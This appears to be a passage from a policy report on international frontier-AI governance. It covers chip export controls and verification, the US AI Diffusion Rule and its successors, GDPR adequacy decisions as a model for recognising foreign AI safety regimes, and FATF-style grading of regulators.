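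A chip ban would therefore give members time to prepare defences against today's dangerous capabilities before outsiders acquired them. If a single careless developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe with a model of today's size, a delay of a few years would help but would not be enough.

### Checking chips after they leave the factory

An exporter that sells chips on the condition that buyers follow safety rules needs a way to check that they do. Ansari surveyed 20 verification mechanisms and rated how close each is to working.

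| Readiness | Examples of what an exporter or inspector could do |
|---|---|
| Available now | Visit data centres, study cloud providers' records, measure electricity use, compare trade statistics |
| Near-term | Keep a registry of chips, check where a chip is |
| Needs research and development | Count a chip's computations securely, prove how a developer trained a model, disable a chip remotely |
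| Speculative | Require several governments to approve a training run before the chips will start |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. A signal cannot travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a smuggled chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be near a server in Kuala Lumpur. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

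Confirming a chip's location does not show that it is being used safely, because a developer could still use it to train a model without any of the required tests. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's electricity and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Secure areas inside a chip could one day prove that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, but current versions do not work across the many chips that a frontier training run needs. Until they do, a chip exporter has to rely on the buyer's national regulator and on inspectors, much as the IAIO would.

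A government with a good laboratory could also defeat controls inside a chip. Ansari replies that such a government could alter individual chips but not many thousands, and that chip inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, need only find evidence of tampering. He worries more about someone corrupting the design or the production line, because one change there would affect every chip.

Importing countries may object to the strongest controls even if they work, because whoever can switch off chips remotely has power over every hospital and ministry that depends on them. At present, the United States would hold most of that power. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

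### Selling only chips with safety features

Gomes would attach the condition to the chip. Manufacturers that built in tamper-resistant modules would gain access to more export markets, and regulators could check the chip wherever it went. He proposes three initial rules. The chip would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, to prevent secret copying. Each chip would report regularly to a licensing authority, and a chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities but not shut down completely. Chips without an internet connection could use licences renewed in person. Regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking, which might ease fears of American control.

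Under this plan, a careful developer in a country with lax rules could still buy chips, which Chips for Peace would not allow. But the country's government would feel less pressure to regulate, and the module would record the amount of computation without showing whether the result was safe. The two approaches could work together if members sold any chip to certified countries and only restricted ones to everyone else. Belfield suggests a similar arrangement, in which countries that could not buy normal chips would get ones that cannot form large clusters. That restriction may not stay effective, since developers are learning to train large models over much slower connections.

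Gomes thinks getting manufacturers to take part will be harder than the engineering. He argues that Nvidia and its competitors would prefer one international standard to many national ones. Buyers who disliked the modules would look for chips without them, but they would have trouble finding new ones while Huawei makes so few chips.

They could, however, keep using chips made before the rule, which would run for years without modules. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counting on a chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. A programme that began in April 2026, when his study appeared, would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034.

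## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the chip rules since

No government has set up a chip club of the kind O'Keefe and Belfield propose. The closest any has come to tiered chip access for the whole world is the US AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that deadline.

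### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, including those made abroad with US technology, to any country. It granted exceptions depending on the destination.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the UK | No cap and generally no licence |
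| Middle group | Most other countries, such as India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Earlier restrictions continued |

The Bureau measured chips by their "total processing performance", or TPP, which is their speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers they process. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the middle group's cap of 790 million TPP came to about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House expected most orders to fall below that limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and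 research organisations.

Exemptions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a Malaysian firm with a data centre in Germany could not use Germany's exemption. Buyers in the allied countries also had to promise not to rent such firms enough computing power to train a frontier model, so a firm could not avoid the cap simply by using a German cloud provider.

### Authorisations for data-centre operators

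Data-centre operators could exceed the national caps if the Bureau granted them trusted status. An operator from any country outside the embargoed group could become a "National Validated End User". It could then have about 40,000 H100s in each country where it operated at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, and these did not count towards the national cap. Three such operators could therefore have brought 960,000 into one middle-group country by 2027. The Bureau set the allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size that it expected the most advanced training runs to need.

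"Universal" status was open only to companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. One authorisation let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed group, but they could place at most 25 per cent of their computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A hypothetical US company with a million chips could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

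The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if a foreign developer had trained them abroad on US chips. The Bureau would normally refuse to let companies from outside the allied group obtain these weights. Published weights were exempt, and so were the weights of closed models weaker than the best published model. Customers anywhere could still use the controlled models over the internet.

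### What earned better treatment

The Bureau said it chose the 18 allies because their governments had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and because their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. A government in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with US policy. Operators earned trusted status by meeting security standards and disclosing, among other things, their business with government and military bodies in embargoed countries.

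None of the conditions the Bureau describes required a developer to show that a model was safe. Adopting stricter safety rules would not by itself have gained a country more chips. Germany and Poland, for example, were both subject to the EU's AI Act, but only Poland had a cap.

The Bureau argues in its explanation that spreading the best models and largest clusters in stages would give experts time to understand the risks of each generation and develop "safety mitigations". This benefit is real, but it comes from the delay, and countries could not earn anything by contributing to it. The US AI Safety Institute was to help determine which published model was the most capable. An untested model in a well-guarded data centre would have met the conditions. So would a dangerous model whose developer published the weights, though O'Keefe would want members to prevent such a release.

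The rule might still have reduced leakage unintentionally. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. A developer seeking weaker safety rules would have had fewer places to go, but one of them would have been the United States, which has no federal licensing law for frontier models.

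### Why the rule failed

The middle group included some of America's closest partners, among them India, Israel and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, report in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that India and Israel complained. The European Commission objected the day the rule was announced, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

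Countries with large data-centre plans had the most to lose. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. The cap was probably generous for most others. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, though they expected India to reach its limit quickly. Some of the anger was therefore about being ranked below other allies, and a club with a published standard might provoke less of it.

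The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened US companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Officials also promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The government faced pressure from US companies that wanted to sell abroad as well as from its allies.

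### What it can show about incentives to join

The complaints are evidence that governments value access to US chips, but they are weak evidence of how much a government would give up for it, since governments give up almost nothing by complaining. The rule was never enforced, so no country had to choose between changing its laws and going without the chips.

Even if fully enforced, the rule would have been a poor test of a safety club. It set out no way for a middle-group country to join the allies, which made the top group resemble the closed clubs that Mehling and colleagues describe. Governments could only choose whether to sign an agreement that would double their cap. If many had signed, it would have shown that they would accept tighter export controls in exchange for more chips, but they might have been much less willing to license their own AI developers.

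The withdrawal does show that an election can remove the penalty in any club that depends on one supplier. The middle power in the earlier example would pay a net $5 billion a year to join and lose $6 billion by staying out. If it thought there was a one in four chance that the supplier would soon drop the penalty, its expected loss from staying out would fall to $4.5 billion, and it would do better to wait. The same is true for any chance above one in six. A country that had passed an expensive law in February 2025 to get better treatment would have lost the reward by the middle of May.

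### Deals, export packages and H200s

The Trump administration turned to deals with individual countries. In the week the administration dropped the rule, Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI data-centre agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned shortly beforehand that such bargaining would be slow. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

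They also listed what Washington might ask for in return for chips, including lower tariffs, more military spending and looser regulation of US technology companies. The last demand would reverse the incentives of a safety club, because a country could gain chips by weakening its AI rules. A government that expected such a demand might even delay safety legislation to avoid having to repeal it.

The Commerce Department meanwhile began to promote sales. In October 2025 it invited comments on an American AI Exports Program (Federal Register, 2025), which supports packages of US chips, models and software for foreign buyers. The US also leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. Trying to sell as much as possible gives the government little reason to turn buyers away over their safety rules.

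In early 2026 the administration also opened a route for chip sales to China. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that the Bureau would license some exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips if the buyers met certain conditions. The government would take a 25 per cent share through an import tariff. The chips are made abroad, but the policy requires a laboratory in the United States to verify their performance before export, so they have to enter the country and incur the tariff.

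IAPS estimates that this could raise about $6.75 billion, which implies sales of $27 billion. It doubts that the arrangement would survive a legal challenge, and objects that China would get millions of chips now in return for optimistic promises about later behaviour. A club that sold chips to outsiders at a surcharge would greatly reduce *P*, the loss from staying outside, because an excluded country would pay more and perhaps get fewer chips instead of losing access to them.

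### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, 18 months after the withdrawal, the Bureau released a replacement rule with a narrower aim, to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, as Alibaba and ByteDance had been doing in Southeast Asia. The rule took effect on 19 November. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

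Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's work between buildings. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

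The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand later takes on a large Chinese customer, it needs a licence for chips it already has, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Exporters must also keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

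A Chinese company can still do substantial training below the limit. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If training achieved 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible assumption, 90 days would give 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is more than twice the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would license a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take over ten years at the same speed.

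The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips, because of the risk of diversion. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that the list already had about 40 countries. Companies headquartered in the US do not need the licences for the five new countries but must report their shipments.

The part closest to a club's trade penalty is the Commerce Department's warning that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says it could restrict imports from them or put organisations on its Entity List, which limits their access to US technology. Governments may already be responding to this kind of pressure. The Vanguard USA reports that, a week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia follows through,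 its government will know more about the computing power on its territory, information a safety regulator would also need.

A club could adapt the rule by checking whether a customer's home country has a comparable safety regime, instead of whether it is under a US arms embargo. But a safety requirement has to apply to the training run, and a check on the customer's home country would let through the developer in the running example, which is based in a country with strict rules and rents machines in one without them. The data centre's operator would have to ask for evidence that the developer had permission for the run.

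The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the Bureau thought it needed a new law. The firm also sees a split inside the government, since the Bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Any safety condition on cloud computing abroad would face the same legal question.

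### Chipmaking equipment and data centres abroad

By December 2026, the annual defence bill included provisions of the MATCH Act that would press allies to match US restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. These provisions would apply a comparability test to export controls, aimed mainly at the few countries that make the equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan. President Trump had also said that US firms are not allowed to build data centres abroad, whereas the Diffusion Rule had let trusted US operators put up to half of their computing power in other countries.

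A ban on building abroad would limit the computing power available to rent in countries with weak safety rules, because five US companies own most of the world's AI compute. It would also concentrate training in the United States, so the safety of frontier models would depend even more on US law. Foreign operators could still buy US chips and fill some of the gap, unless the US government restricted those sales too.

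The two measures could also work against each other. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that if the United States kept its chips from close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on equipment controls or relax their own. A ban on US data centres in those countries would be milder, since they could still buy chips, but it would give them a similar grievance just as Congress asked them for more help. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also doubted that the United States could add electricity fast enough to do without data centres in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway.

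## GDPR adequacy decisions as a template for recognizing foreign AI rules

Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-group country could not have joined the group of close allies by changing its laws. The EU has let countries qualify for freer transfers of personal data by changing their laws since 1995. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a 1995 directive in 2018, restricts the export of personal data. The European Commission can lift the restriction for a country by adopting an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. The EU introduced the restriction to prevent arbitrage. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by noyb, points out that without it, a company could escape EU privacy rules by sending the data abroad. noyb is the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, whose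 complaints have twice led the EU's highest court to strike down an adequacy decision on the United States.

### How the Commission decides

Article 45 of the GDPR, in *Chapter V Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, lists what the Commission must examine when it assesses adequacy. The Commission looks at a country's privacy law and how the country applies it, including what police and intelligence services may do with the data and whether individuals can go to court. It also checks that an independent authority enforces the law and considers the country's international commitments. It can limit its finding to one territory or sector, or recognise an international organisation.

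The Commission publishes a draft decision and sends it to the European Data Protection Board, the body of national privacy regulators, which gives a non-binding opinion. If representatives of the member states then vote to approve the decision, the Commission adopts it. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these steps took 143 days for Brazil, from 5 September 2025 to 26 January 2026, and that the Board's opinion ran to 145 pages. The preparation took much longer. Mondaq's *EU–Brazil Mutual Adequacy* traces the process back to Brazil's adoption of its data protection law in 2018.

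After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must amend, suspend or repeal the decision, with immediate effect in urgent cases, and consult the country's government about a remedy. Transfers already made remain lawful.

A company can still send data to a country that has no adequacy decision, usually by signing standard contractual clauses, the Commission's model contract, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The sender must also check that the destination country's law allows the recipient to keep that promise, which is a demanding task for a private firm. TikTok, whose staff in China could see European users' data, had assessed its transfers to that country several times. In April 2025 Ireland's regulator found the assessments inadequate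 and fined the company €530 million for this and for telling users too little (Arthur Cox, *Data Transfers In 2025*, 2026). TikTok has appealed.

### Who has qualified

Rijo's list, current in September 2026, has 17 entries.

| Decision adopted | Recognised |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2012 | Andorra, Argentina, Canada (commercial organisations only), Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, Isle of Man, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay |
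| 2019 | Japan |
| 2021 | South Korea, United Kingdom |
| 2023 | United States (only companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles) |
| 2025 | European Patent Organisation |
| 2026 | Brazil |

Only 12 of the 17 entries on the EU's adequacy list are sovereign states, out of about 160 states outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The list has gained about one state every two years since the first decisions in July 2000. Kenya may be next. It finished two years of technical talks with the Commission in November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*, and would be the first African country on the list once both sides complete their formal procedures.

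### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan qualified although its law fell short of the EU's in places. Its data protection authority wrote binding extra rules that applied only to data from the EU. For example, Japanese law gave people no right to see data that a company planned to delete within six months, and the extra rules gave Europeans that right. Japan recognised the EU in return on the same day in January 2019.

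Kennedys' *EU* (2026) describes the "mutual" adequacy arrangement between Brazil and the EU as two separate, unilateral decisions that they coordinated and announced together. Either side can withdraw its own decision without the other's consent.

The United Kingdom took the GDPR into its own law when it left the EU. The Commission adopted adequacy decisions for the UK in June 2021 but, because the UK was now free to change its rules, set them to expire after four years. As that date approached, the UK was adopting a new data law. The Commission extended the decisions in June 2025 and renewed them on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*. An ordinary four-year review leaves a decision in force unless the Commission acts against it, but the UK's decisions would have lapsed if the Commission had not decided in its favour again.

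### Three attempts with the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission has never recognised the whole country. Each of its three US decisions covered only companies that publicly promised to follow agreed privacy principles.

| Arrangement | Period | Duration | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 to October 2015 | 15 years | Struck down in *Schrems I* |
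| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | 4 years | Struck down in *Schrems II* |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Over 3 years so far | Upheld in 2025, appeal pending |

After Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, Schrems complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook could not protect his data from the agency. The regulator thought the Commission's Safe Harbor decision had settled the matter. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2015, holding that national regulators may examine such a complaint despite an adequacy decision, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU*. The Court also held that a foreign country's rules need not be identical to the EU's, but that their protection must be "essentially equivalent" and work in practice. It struck down Safe Harbor, and its ruling left the Commission little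 discretion in later cases.

The Court struck down Privacy Shield because it found that US surveillance powers went too far and that Europeans had no sufficient way to challenge them. It allowed companies to keep using standard contractual clauses, but the data must still receive essentially equivalent protection (Wahl 2020, *EU-US Data Transfers*), and a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency.

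The Data Privacy Framework rests on an October 2022 order by President Biden that limited surveillance and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that this court was not independent and that the limits on bulk collection were too weak. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected his case on 3 September 2025. The General Court assessed the US system as it stood when the Commission adopted the adequacy decision in 2023, so it did not consider later events. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

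The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 may matter more than the appeal. It allows the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the companies' promises, and the European Commission's 2023 adequacy decision relied on the law that protected FTC members from dismissal, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) explains. noyb counts 259 references to the FTC's independence in the adequacy decision and wants the Commission to withdraw it. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to examine the question.

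Officials on both sides still defend the framework. In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reports that a US official said the FTC can enforce the promises as before, and that a Commission official spoke of an "ongoing assessment". More than 3,700 companies and other organisations take part, so withdrawal would be disruptive. The case also shows that a regime can change while its rules stay the same, since the privacy principles are still those the Commission approved in 2023 but the president now has more power over the body that enforces them.

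The Commission had commercial and diplomatic reasons to find the United States adequate, and did so three times. An independent court overturned the first two findings, but only after a private complaint. The first had been in force for 13 years before Schrems complained.

### The Brussels effect in data law

Some countries have moved their laws towards the EU's. Japan later dropped the six-month exception from its general law, giving its own residents the right it had first given to Europeans. South Korea has amended its law since 2021 to strengthen individual rights, although the Commission's first review still found weaknesses in enforcement and in onward transfers to other countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU–Korea data pact supports €150b trade, but gaps in safeguards flagged*. Brazil's law has the same basic structure as the GDPR.

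Japan wrote specific rules to get an adequacy decision, which is better evidence of influence on foreign law than exists for the carbon border charge. The other cases are weaker, because governments also pass privacy laws for their own voters, and Brazil waited more than seven years for its decision. The prospect of adequacy may have influenced the content of Brazil's law more than the choice to pass one.

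The United States is the hardest test of the adequacy model. It has lost EU recognition twice, and each time the government negotiated a replacement. The second replacement changed how US intelligence agencies work, which few trade measures could have done. But Congress has not passed a general privacy law, and the privacy group noyb points out that a president can change the Biden executive order behind those changes at any time.

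The EU's penalty for lacking an adequacy decision is small. A country without one keeps access to the EU market, though its companies pay for contracts and legal advice and risk fines. Mondaq's *A New Era For Personal Data Transfers* (2026) cites an estimate, presented by Brazil's data authority, that adequacy will increase digital trade by 7 to 9 per cent. That gain might encourage a government that already wants a privacy law to finish it, but it is unlikely to persuade one that doesn't.

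### Drafting an AI adequacy procedure

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 45. Its closest provision allows testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to certify high-risk AI systems. A country with strict AI rules that wanted a full recognition procedure would first set a condition for frontier models to enter its market. Developers from approved countries could then meet that condition with the evidence their own regulator had accepted.

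The strict country's AI safety institute would examine the foreign regime and publish a report, since its staff can tell good tests from poor ones. A board of regulators with no responsibility for trade would comment on the report. Ministers would decide, but they would have to give reasons for departing from the report, and a court could review those reasons. The US data cases suggest that ministers will want to approve an important trading partner whatever the report says.

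To be recognized, a foreign regime should match the domestic one on the duties that prevent serious harm. Developers would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, test the model for agreed dangerous capabilities, protect its weights from theft and report serious incidents. The regulator would need the power to stop a run or a release. Copyright and labelling rules would not have to match, because each extra requirement would disqualify more countries. Assessors would also need criteria for how well a regulator performs, and the Financial Action Task Force's grades for money-laundering controls are one model.

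An adequacy test for AI rules should also cover the security services, as Article 45 does. Assessors would ask whether the government can release a developer from its duties by calling a model a defence project, as it could under the IAIO plan. They would also ask who can dismiss the regulator. The British and American AI institutes both sit inside government departments, so either would probably fail the EU's test of independence if it became the licensing authority.

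The strict country could recognise a foreign regime for only some models or tests. Suppose the middle power in the earlier examples has excellent cybersecurity testers but no biologists. The strict country would accept its cybersecurity results, but its developers would take the biological tests in the strict country. If the biological tests cost $40 million of the $200 million total (invented figures), recognition would save a developer $160 million per model. The strict country might also accept all of the middle power's approvals for smaller models and none for the largest.

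The Data Privacy Framework could be a model for another kind of partial decision, for countries that have no AI safety law. Developers there could commit to published safety duties, and their government would punish any that broke the commitment. The United States could join such a scheme without a licensing law. But the scheme would depend on an agency willing to act against a leading national company, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has made that harder to guarantee.

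As a fallback, a careful developer in an unrecognised country could sign a contract with the strict country's regulator. The developer would agree to give notice before training, open its records to inspectors, pay for the full set of tests and name a local company that accepts liability. The notice must come early because tests on a finished model cannot replace a check before training. The developer in the running example, which trained in the lax country without telling anyone, would have to start again or stay out of the market.

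This fallback would be fairer to firms than a club's ban, but it would relieve the pressure on their governments, as contract clauses do for data transfers. The middle power would pay a net $5 billion a year to adopt the club's rules, but would lose $6 billion if the club shut its firms out. With a fallback, its firms might release ten frontier models a year in club markets and pay $200 million for testing each one. Staying outside would then cost $2 billion a year, less than adopting the rules, so the government would no longer adopt them. The club would have to raise the price of the fallback above $500 million a model to change that result, and few firms would use it at that price.

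If the foreign regulator stopped enforcing its rules, the safety institute should be able to suspend recognition at once, with ministers confirming or reversing the suspension within a few weeks. New models would then have to use the fallback. Article 45 of the GDPR protects past transfers, and an AI version could keep existing models on sale, but only while the institute rechecked the riskiest ones, because an untested model could go on causing harm for as long as people used it.

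Four years between reviews is too long for AI. At the average pace of the releases that GovAI counted, just four developers would release about 190 models in that time. The strict country could instead let each decision lapse after two years unless ministers renewed it. The Commission first set a similar limit of four years for the UK. Assessors would approve how the foreign regulator chooses and updates its tests, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. An earlier review would follow events such as a change in the law, the dismissal of the regulator's head, or the discovery of a dangerous capability that the foreign tests missed.

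Even with these changes, the assessors might struggle to keep up. The 143 days for Brazil cover only the formal steps taken after the Commission had formed its view. But an AI procedure would need fewer decisions, because only a few countries have developers that can train frontier models.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An adequacy decision controls the transfer of personal data out of the EU, whereas the procedure above controls which models come in. The closest AI parallels are exporting chips or weights and sending a training run abroad. A strict country could forbid its developers to train frontier models or store their weights abroad, except in recognised countries. This would reduce leakage without forcing all training to happen at home. If it recognised Indonesia, for example, a domestic developer could rent machines there because an Indonesian regulator would supervise the run.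 Domestic developers would still compete with foreign rivals that can train wherever they like.

EU data law protects people in the EU, including when their data is sent abroad, so the EU does not need to know how a Brazilian shop treats its Brazilian customers. A country with strict AI rules does need to know what foreign developers do in their own countries, because a model never sold in the strict country could still help someone attack its hospitals or release a pathogen. An adequacy procedure, like any market-access condition, gives the strict country no leverage over the developer of such a model.

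Recognising foreign AI rules also leaves less room for failure than GDPR adequacy does. If a few companies in a country with an adequacy decision mishandle European data, the harm can be serious, but it falls on particular people and a regulator can order the companies to stop. The Commission can therefore reasonably recognise a country whose system works well on the whole. With frontier AI, one missed model could cause a disaster, so the assessors would have to look at the weakest part of a foreign regime, and above all at how it treats its most capable developer.

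It is also unclear who could bring a challenge like Schrems's. He could complain because the data was his, and the Court could rely on his rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Someone who thinks a recognised country tests its models badly may have no such personal claim. The law could give named research groups or the safety institute a right to challenge a decision in court. Even then, litigation would often be too slow. The Court ruled on Schrems's first complaint more than two years after he made it, and an AI developer could replace a disputed model several times in that period.

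Dependence on the United States would make withdrawing recognition even harder. European companies relied heavily on US cloud services when the Court struck down Privacy Shield, and the Commission spent the next three years securing a replacement. The United States also has most of the world's AI compute. A country that declared US safety rules inadequate could lose some of its access to frontier models, either because their developers refused the fallback or because the US government retaliated.

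## How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries, and how AI regimes could be compared

A country that recognises foreign AI rules has to judge how well the foreign regulator works, and it can't do that from the text of the foreign law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has the most developed method for this kind of assessment.

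### Separate grades for law and practice

Each FATF evaluation gives a country two sets of grades. For technical compliance, assessors compare its laws with 40 recommendations. For effectiveness, they look at 11 outcomes that a working system should produce. According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022), the emphasis is on effectiveness, and assessors should concentrate on the areas of highest risk, not on cases where convictions are easy to obtain.

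For example, a country might require every company to register its real owners. The law would earn a good grade for technical compliance. But if nobody checks the register and criminals list their drivers as owners, the country should still get a low grade for effectiveness.

FATF puts the burden on each country to prove that its measures work, so a government that keeps no records can't benefit from the lack of evidence against it. An affirmative safety requirement puts the same burden on an AI developer.

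Assessors from other member countries write a detailed report with recommended actions and deadlines. The IMF and the World Bank use the same method. The country then has three years to fix the problems (FATF 2022). If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern. FATF aims to evaluate every member within six years, down from an average of ten in earlier rounds, starting with countries that have large financial sectors, high risks or old evaluations.

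Peer assessors know the work, but they may be lenient because their own governments will be assessed by colleagues from other countries. A six-year review cycle would suit AI even less than the four-year cycle for adequacy reviews.

Countries have improved their laws much more than their results. FATF's 2022 review reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness* lists weak areas including investigations and prosecutions, and the transparency of company ownership. The gap between laws and results is to be expected if governments respond to grades in the easiest way, since passing a law is easier than prosecuting well-connected people.

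### Politics and the public lists

FATF can put a country with serious failings on a public list, which can reduce foreign money flowing into it. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to an improvement plan, and the "black list" is for the worst cases. Members decide by consensus, so governments can lobby for or against a listing.

In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Since the 2022 invasion, Ukraine has asked FATF to blacklist Russia. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not list it in 2023 or 2024. These cases show that governments lobby, but not how often lobbying decides the result. Pakistan had real failings, and FATF removed it from the list in October 2022 after it completed its action plans. Russia had done fairly well in its 2019 evaluation, so FATF had a technical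 reason not to list it.

FATF has since revised the process to focus its lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk and to give more support to countries with little capacity.

FATF's formal criteria for listing a country are based mostly on its number of bad grades, which would be a mistake for AI. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for preventing the misuse of companies, but the country did well enough elsewhere to stay off the lists. The harm from money laundering accumulates, so strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. With frontier AI, the weakest part of a regime matters most, so it would be better to use the US aviation test, which downgrades a country for failing a single element.

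### Three tests for an AI regime

A strict country could judge a foreign safety regime by whether it has the same rules, achieves the same outcome, or has working enforcement. EU data law uses a mixture, requiring protection that is "essentially equivalent" and works in practice. The World Trade Organization has ruled on whether a foreign programme was "comparable in effectiveness".

Comparing rules is the easiest, because lawyers can do it from the published texts, but the texts may differ on points that matter little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's rules with South Korea's. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained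 with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside South Korea's. If the most dangerous models are all above 10²⁶, the two regimes may still give similar protection.

Comparing rules can also mean rejecting a regime that works. The mapping lists no binding law for Japan, only guidance and a strategy. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", because they can lose government contracts if they ignore it. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI.

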